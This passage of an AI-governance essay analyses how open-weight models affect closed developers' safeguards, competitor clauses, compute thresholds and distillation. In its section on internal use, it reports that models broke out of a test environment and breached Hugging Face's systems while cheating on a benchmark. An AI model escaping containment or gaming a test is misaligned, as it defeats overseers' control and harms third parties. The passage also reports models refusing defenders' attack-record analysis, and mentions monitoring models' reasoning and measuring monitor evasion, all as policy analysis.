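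The lag gives defenders time as well. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April let selected teams find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights did not appear until August. But finding a flaw does not protect users until they install a fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to the Firefox browser to attack people who had not yet received them, for about $1,000 in compute. A lag of several months is enough for a large software company that updates its products automatically, but much too short for organisations that run old equipment and replace it every ten years.

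### Linux in 1999 or Linux later

In 1999 Linux could not yet do the work of large servers. It then improved faster than the demands on those servers grew, until it could replace commercial Unix on most of them. If open-weight AI models instead stay a steady few months behind closed ones, there will be some work that only closed models can do for as long as those models keep improving, but open-weight models will be able to do the same work a few months later. A customer whose needs do not change can eventually switch to a free model and will have no reason to switch back.

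The effect on revenue therefore depends on how much customers spend on abilities that are only a few months old. Interconnects argued that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open-weight models cut the price of older ones. Mozilla found that either kind of model could handle tasks of under eight hours. It also found that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

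Substitution has gone furthest in software development. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for work of real economic value. They also reported that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. The figures are from different months, and cheaper tokens bring in less money, so this shows heavy use rather than an equal share of revenue. For routine coding, open-weight models are already further along as substitutes than Linux was on business servers in 1999.

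The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. With a lag of 4.4 months and closed models doubling the length of task they can complete every 5.5 months, Mozilla calculated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If closed models doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. Faster progress would help closed developers keep customers with the most demanding work, even if the lag never grew.

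A danger threshold is a fixed level of ability, so once an open-weight model has passed it, a better closed model does not change that. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had probably passed the threshold for attacks on small, poorly defended networks, so in this area open-weight models are more like Linux after it had caught up. Some developers already assess their models' risk against open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its model's hacking ability as in line with comparable open-weight models, and gives its lowest risk rating only to models that do not materially increase the threat compared with them.

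The gap between open-weight and closed models is much less certain in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High risk in that area in July 2026. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months AISI found for hacking, a free equivalent would appear between November 2026 and February 2027, but AISI cautioned against applying its hacking results to other abilities. For now, a closed developer's safeguards may still be keeping dangerous biological help from people who could not get it elsewhere, even as its coding customers compare its prices with a free model.

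## When a free rival gives a company reason to relax its safeguards

A free model can give a closed developer two reasons to weaken its safeguards. The first is commercial, since safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes frustrate customers, who can now switch to a downloadable model. The second is that a filter prevents fewer attacks once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument, that a free rival gives members of a standard reason to relax their duties or leave, could be true for either reason. The two reasons need separate tests because they affect different companies and different safeguards.

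### Who gains from free models

The commercial effect depends mostly on what a company sells.

| Main business | Examples | Effect of a good free model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | More customers need chips to run it |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon | Customers rent machines to run it |
| Advertising | Meta | AI features become cheaper to add |
| Access to its own closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Some customers leave and others expect lower prices |

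Google fits the last three rows at once, and it also designs its own chips.

Companies had to take a public position on open models in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed American developers and that the Trump administration was weighing action against Chinese models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 24 other organisations including IBM, asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories argued that customers could use free models for routine work, pay for the best closed models only when they needed them, and avoid depending on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'.

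Downloadable models help Nvidia sell chips. Google and Amazon can run AI on chips they designed, but a hospital or a regional cloud company usually has to buy chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out that such buyers are the ones who run open-weight models on their own equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in January that open models generated a quarter of all tokens.

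OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Signing committed OpenAI to nothing, so its signature is weak evidence that free models help the company. Axios expected free models to make AI more like a commodity, which could reduce profits at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepared to go public.

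Anthropic did not sign. In Anthropic's published reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train their models on other companies' model outputs on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

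Compulsory tests for everyone would also help Anthropic commercially, because its free competitors would have to do some of the work it already does. Critics such as David Sacks, a White House adviser, have warned that such rules could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence about the danger, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

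Nvidia resembles IBM in profiting from free software that runs on its machines. But it does not depend on selling access to a closed model, so it has little to gain from cutting safeguards on one. Among the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, Google is closest to IBM's position. It could lose some sales of its Gemini models and still earn money from customers who run free models in its cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to Santa Cruz, which sold the kind of operating system that Linux provided for free, although their products are much further ahead of the free alternative than Santa Cruz's was.

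Google poses a different risk to a shared safety standard than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google is in a better financial position to keep its own safeguards, but it has a financial reason to host other developers' models that lack them. Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to want strict rules that bind everyone, but they also have more to lose if they follow such rules alone.

### When competition lowers care

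Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each has an ability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its progress is c − s, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

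Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning would then be about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It prefers to overtake when s is greater than d/e. The most safety the leader can choose without provoking this is therefore:

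leader's safety = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model a leader can be careful when it is far ahead or when nobody minds losing very much.

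Only the nearest rival matters in this version of the model. Suppose a closed competitor is 0.1 behind the leader and an open-weight developer is 0.3 behind. Removing the open-weight developer would not change the leader's level of care, because the closed competitor would still be the nearest rival. Since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, the nearest rival to Anthropic or OpenAI is usually another closed developer. An open-weight developer would reduce the leader's care only if it moved into second place.

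Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can raise the danger, and so can giving teams more information about each other's abilities. The second result is a problem for a safety standard, which calls for companies to publish what their models can do. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. Publishing test results is less of a problem if something such as an auditor or a law stops the team from giving up that safety.

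The model fits the AI business imperfectly because it assumes a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can win customers back. It also leaves out prices, which a free competitor affects more directly than a paid one does.

Suppose a closed developer has 1,000 customers, each worth $100 in profit a month, and 5 percent of them leave if it delays a release for safety work. The delay costs it $5,000 a month. If a free model then arrives, twice as many customers might leave during a delay, but if competition has also cut the profit on each to $40, the delay costs only $4,000. The company has slightly less to gain from rushing, but its monthly profit after the delay is $36,000 instead of $95,000, and it has to pay for all its safety work out of that. A free rival could therefore weaken safeguards by shrinking the budget for them, even if no executive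 decides to rush releases.

Safeguards can also lose sales directly. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face relied on open ones. A closed developer that loses customers this way has a legitimate reason to loosen its filters for defenders, but it is hard to do so without loosening them for everyone.

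A company can also have commercial reasons to keep its safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, notes that a good safety record can win cautious customers, attract business partners and staff, and protect a company's reputation after an accident. A closed developer can't beat a free model on the price of a licence, so it may have to compete on reliability and trust. This gives it the most reason to keep safeguards that customers want for their own benefit, such as protection of their data.

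### What a safeguard prevents once a free model exists

The argument about harm does not depend on profits. Even a company that cared only about the public might ask whether a filter's benefits outweighed its drawbacks when attackers could use another model.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and each has a 2 percent chance of success using a closed model that has no safeguards. On average, two would succeed. Perfect safeguards on that model would prevent both successes if the attackers had no other model and could not succeed without one.

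Now suppose that 90 of the 100 would switch to an open-weight model that is equally helpful. With perfect safeguards on the closed model, those 90 still produce 1.8 successful attacks on average, so the safeguards prevent only 0.2. If the open-weight model gives attackers a 1 percent chance of success, the 90 produce 0.9 successful attacks and the safeguards prevent 1.1.

| Situation | Successes with no safeguards on the closed model | Successes with perfect safeguards | Attacks prevented |
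|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 switch to an equal open-weight model | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90 switch to an open-weight model that is half as helpful | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 switch to an equal open-weight model | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the safeguards cost the same in every case, preventing each attack costs ten times as much in the second row as in the first. This is the strongest reason for a company to spend the money on something else, such as helping hospitals repair their software.

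The result depends on how many attackers switch, how good the free model is, and how much harm an attack does. Preventing 0.2 attacks might not justify an expensive filter against minor fraud, but it would easily justify one against a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

A new closed model may go several months before a free model matches it, and its safeguards have their full effect until then. Suppose the closed model stays on sale for a year, an equally capable open-weight model arrives after four months, and attackers make the same number of attempts each month. The safeguards prevent two attacks per hundred attempts for the first four months and 0.2 for the other eight. That averages 0.8 over the year, or 40 percent of the original rate. A company that dropped the safeguards at launch because it expected a free equal would be removing them when they prevent the most attacks.

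### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

Existing models also influenced OpenAI's decision to publish its own weights. In July 2025 it delayed gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released that year, for further safety tests. OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges that required writing and running code.

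The altered model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It was slightly better at some biology tasks than other open-weight models, but did not add substantially to the capabilities people could already download. OpenAI published the weights in August.

The first comparison mattered at least as much as the second. If even the altered model was below High, OpenAI's own policy did not require the safeguards it reserves for High models, whatever its rivals had released. OpenAI therefore did not cross a danger threshold and then point to a competitor as an excuse.

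However, CFG objected that the comparison with other open-weight models relied on a changing baseline and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. Once released, gpt-oss became part of that baseline, so the next developer could compare its own model with it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and users produced hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards.

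### What competitor clauses allowed in 2025

A competitor clause applies the argument about harm to models that have crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft considered how much a model added beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read strictly, Meta's test would not count a model as critical if an equally capable one was available.

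Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and after talking to governments. By October 2024, the exception was much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

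OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with more conditions. To adjust its safeguards, it had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

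Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision that let it adjust the security around a model's weights if comparable public models had weaker security.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that a company acting alone can reduce the total risk by only a limited amount. The worked example supports this argument when nearly all attackers know about an equally good free model and can use it.

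Neither company mentioned competitive disadvantage as a reason in its framework, but Williams and colleagues thought it was probably a concern. A marginal-risk clause can serve both purposes, and outsiders can't easily tell which one led a company to use it.

### How the companies changed their policies

| Company | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could lower required safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones | Separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone |
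| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards after meeting several conditions | Was still applying the 2025 framework in September, with a rewrite in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust the security of weights if comparable public models had weaker security | Considers rivals' models when judging weight security and safeguards against misuse |

Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026 it stopped promising to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. Anthropic feared that less careful developers would take the lead if a careful one paused, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time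 that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's policy no longer has a separate exception for careless rivals, because the company has dropped the general promise that the exception limited. If Anthropic now relies on competitors' risks in making a decision, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. Normally, only the chief executive and one designated officer need to approve it.

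Anthropic also promised to delay its work in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protection, and delay if it has to.

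A single careless rival can release Anthropic from both promises. If an open-weight developer were about to reach that level, Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead, so the first promise would not apply. The second would not apply either, because the developer would find it very hard to argue that catastrophic risk was under control when anyone could download and retrain the model. Anthropic wrote that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises do not cover, but that leaves the decision to the company when pressure is greatest.

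In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Unlike a quiet exception, the change at least lets everyone see how far the company is prepared to bind itself. It is still a clear case of a member weakening its duties while continuing to support common rules. Anthropic cited competition in general, which comes from open-weight developers but also from OpenAI, Google and every other closed competitor.

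OpenAI's position is less settled. The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and it still referred to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains no competitor clause. But OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's competitor clause remained part of the company's own rules.

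Google's April 2026 revision of its safety framework made some rules stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, says it raised the recommended security for models that could be misused. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also says that if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. Google weighs this alongside other considerations, including how well its safeguards work and how many people will use the model.

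### The case against measuring risk by one's rivals

A company that wants to use a competitor clause has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues argued that companies can easily misjudge each of these. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. Rivals may exaggerate what a model can do or keep some of its safeguards secret, and a company under pressure may be too ready to believe that others are careless.

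The first two problems are much smaller when the rival is an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, test it for as long as they like and try to remove its refusals. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would be hard to meet for a closed competitor but fairly easy for Kimi K3. Its promise to remain more protective than the other developer would also require much less of the company, because almost any working filter is more protective than a downloaded model whose refusals users can remove.

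The third condition remains difficult. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identified several assumptions that may not hold:

- Attackers know that the riskier model exists. Some may know only a famous closed model, especially if nobody has publicised what the free one can do.
- Attackers can switch easily. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a company willing to host it, and some people will stay with the service they already use.
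- Attackers gain nothing from using two models together. In practice, one may be better at planning and the other more willing to answer.

The last point can change the worked example considerably. Suppose the 90 attackers who know about the open-weight model could raise their chance of success from 2 to 2.5 percent by combining it with an unprotected closed model. Without safeguards on the closed model, the whole group would average 2.45 successes. With perfect safeguards, the 90 would have only the open-weight model and would average 1.8. The safeguards would prevent 0.65 attacks on average, more than three times as many as when combining the models gives no advantage.

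Some harms do not involve attackers. A model that gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user does more damage when more people use it, and a rival's failures don't reduce the harm to those people. Risks from models acting on their own may also add up. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second, independent model with the same chance nearly doubles the total risk.

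Small increases in risk also accumulate, as they can under DeepSeek's relative tiers. If ten companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 5 percent, and each correctly considers its own share minor, together they raise the risk by 63 percent. Williams and colleagues distinguished this slow drift from a sudden collapse, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. A steady supply of slightly stronger open-weight models seems more likely to cause drift, since no single release gives anyone an obvious reason to object.

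Other industries rarely accept such reasoning. Williams and colleagues remarked that an aircraft maker could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people. They also compared the problem to a worker who develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would hold all the operators responsible.

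Given these objections, a company should have to estimate how many attackers would switch, and how much the two models together would help them, before it claims that a safeguard no longer matters. The objections don't show that it should keep every safeguard regardless of the drawbacks. OpenAI's clause comes closest to requiring these estimates, but OpenAI would be judging its own case.

### Duties that keep their value

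A free model reduces the value of some safeguards much more than others.

| Duty | Value once an equally capable free model exists |
|---|---|
| Blocking misuse | Lower, because many attackers can switch |
| Protecting weights from theft | Lower, because a thief could download an equal model |
| Preventing accidental harm to a company's own users | Mostly unchanged, because the harm depends on how many people use the model |
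| Controlling the company's own internal use | Unchanged, because the danger comes from what the company's systems can reach |
| Testing new models | Unchanged, because a company must test its model to know whether a free one is equal |

Internal use matters because companies now let their models write code, run experiments and help train their successors. According to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The existence of Kimi K3 would not have made that break-in less harmful.

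Google's framework reflects this difference. It lists the abilities and safeguards of rivals' models as a consideration for safeguards against misuse by customers, but not for safeguards against models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. The latter safeguards also cover high-risk internal use. For the security of weights, however, Google allows comparison with rivals' models in both areas.

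OpenAI tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face incident. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was working to secure its research environments and monitor the reasoning its models write out before they act. By November it was monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Constantin put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

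Because of that cost, competition can weaken internal controls. A rival that skips the monitoring has more compute left for research. A free model doesn't make OpenAI's monitoring less useful, but it can reduce the income that pays for it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued in a proposal for common limits that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and described its own pause in training and testing its most capable models as competitively costly.

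### Whether companies have relaxed

Open-weight models became much stronger during 2026, so companies' behavior should have begun to reflect premise 4, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic weakened its written commitments in February and blamed competition. But in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic held back its latest model to strengthen its protections against hacking. OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities with stronger safeguards, although Kimi K3 was already available to download.

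These cases are an imperfect test of whether a free rival leads companies to relax their safeguards. OpenAI had just seen its own models break into another company, which gave it a strong reason to act regardless of its competitors. Both companies were also protecting models more capable than any free one, so the safeguards still had most of their value. A company under the same pressure might behave differently if anyone could download a free substitute for its model.

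Premise 4 is therefore partly right. A free rival gives closed developers a reason to relax safeguards against misuse, especially when the free model is equally capable, well known and easy to use. It gives them no comparable reason to relax controls on how they use their own models internally. Commercial pressure affects every kind of safeguard, but much of it comes from other closed developers and would remain without open-weight models.

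If free models do lead companies to relax their safeguards, companies will probably start with the hacking filters on older and cheaper closed models. Free models already match many of these closed models, profit margins on them are likely to be thin, and security professionals have legitimate complaints about refusals. A company could loosen those filters without touching the safeguards on its best model, and could argue with some justification that the marginal risk is small. Loosening biological safeguards would be much harder to defend while nobody has shown that a free model gives equal help.

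## What compute and model access can still control

Anyone with a home computer could contribute to Linux, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations own or can rent that many, and large data centres are hard to hide. A government or industry body might therefore be able to hold the companies that train such models to a safety standard, which nobody could have done with Linux's volunteers. If so, premise 5, that nothing else holds members to the standard, is wrong.

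The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold. A cluster of 25,000 would take about four months and cost around $140 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Volunteers could not pay that, but many large companies and governments could.

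The chips are also less concentrated than the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so watching only the best-known developers would miss most of the world's capacity. The cluster in the example would be less than 0.2 percent of the world total.

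### Three uses of compute

Developers use compute to train a model, run experiments that improve the next one, and run finished models for users. A chip shortage affects each use differently.

| Use | Chips needed | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Usually thousands, closely connected, for weeks or months | New models arrive later or are weaker |
| Experiments | Many smaller groups, which can be in different places | The developer tries fewer ideas |
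| Running a model | A few for one user, or hundreds of thousands for a popular service | Fewer people can use the model at once |

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Generating 44 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take as much compute as its original training run. The hosting company Fireworks was handling about that many tokens a day across all its models by August 2026, so running a popular model can soon take more compute than training it did.

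A single attacker needs far less compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s, which rents for $16 an hour at the same assumed price. A compute shortage could therefore stop a company from serving millions of customers but have little effect on a criminal who needs only one copy.

Limits on the number of chips also become less restrictive over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

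Of all the uses of compute, experiments are the hardest for outsiders to see. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better methods have recently improved models more than extra compute has. An outsider who counted a company's chips would not know how many were being used to develop its next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, and gives Anthropic's own figures.

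### Legal thresholds and efficient models

Several laws impose special duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute, such as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Lawmakers like this measure because developers can calculate it before training from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, while tests for dangerous abilities require a model to test. The threshold also spares small developers the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

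The right level for a compute threshold is disputed. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He put the leading models near 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and argued that the proposed threshold would burden small developers and help their richest competitors.

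Four days later Anthropic published figures that complicate both sides of that dispute. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available at release, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute. A 10²⁶ threshold applied only to individual models would therefore miss most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

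The news alarmed people who had hoped to enforce international agreements by monitoring large groups of chips. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first, and worried that unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" left room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that guess is right, the threshold still covers the models that matter most, at least for now.

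A fixed compute threshold will cover fewer capable models each year unless lawmakers lower it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Lowering the threshold to match would also bring in many weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 and the Swiss model Apertus were each trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and neither is now close to the best.

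OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better methods as well as extra compute. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Three of Anthropic's older Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against o3's 149.

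Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create other safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work on the next model AI is doing. This combination indicates danger better than a count of operations, but it requires far more cooperation from the developer.

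### How far behind a smaller developer would be

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute that a leading company used for its latest model. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor g every year, the smaller developer can match that model after t years, when gᵗ = 10. Therefore:

t = log 10 / log g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6, so the delay is log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years.

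They reached that estimate by combining the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that models built by the same method follow a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

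The result depends heavily on k, which came from only twelve models. Ho and colleagues gave a range for the yearly gain from 1 (no progress) to 50.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 1 | Never catches up |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4 | 1.7 years |
| Average k (central estimate) | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Average k, following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9 | 1.0 years |
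| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20 | 0.8 years |
| Top of the range | 50 | 0.6 years |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which was much higher than earlier research had found, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The calculation also assumes that the smaller developer learns each new method as soon as the leader does, and that the method helps equally at every scale. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates why with invented numbers: a design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many methods work like this, a developer with few chips gets less from them and falls more than 1.3 years behind.

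A third assumption behind the 1.3-year estimate, that the smaller developer's compute never grows, has the opposite effect and lengthens the delay. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models was rising by 0.55 units a year, with better methods accounting for about 0.3. By their equation, the rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If the smaller developer's compute grows at the same rate, staying at a tenth of the leader's, the combined gain from more compute and better methods is 27-fold a year. The delay is then log 10 / log 27, or about 0.7 years.

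That is closer to the three-to-seven-month lags that evaluators measured for open-weight models in the second half of 2026. It also suggests that a large advantage in chips gives a surprisingly short lead. By the same reasoning, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to three to seven times less compute.

The companies may differ less in how much compute they use to train a model than in how many chips they own. Leading developers use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Anthropic's figures show that a strong model can come from a fairly modest training run.

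### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that produced those answers.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in January 2025 with its own R1 model. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, instead of on these examples, solved 47 percent.

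Collecting such answers from a competitor doesn't have to cost much. If each of 800,000 answers ran to 5,000 tokens and the competitor charged $15 per million tokens, the whole set would cost $60,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a large training run. The buyer would still need a good model to start from, because distillation mostly transfers skills to a model that already has broad knowledge.

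Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because a distilled model's compute total omits the compute spent on the stronger model it learned from. The 1.3-year figure therefore applies to developers that don't use distillation. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader with less compute, though it will struggle to get ahead of the model it is copying.

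A closed developer can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning and limiting who may use its best model. These measures are hard to apply well because a question sent to train a rival model may look identical to a student's, and a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. When the stronger model has open weights, its developer cannot limit the questions at all. Limits on chips and limits on access therefore depend on each other, because a country can withhold chips from a developer while its own companies sell that developer model answers to train on.

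### The American chip rules

Since 2023 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied. But a Chinese developer could rent chips in another country without importing any. When it announced a new rule in November, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on shipments.

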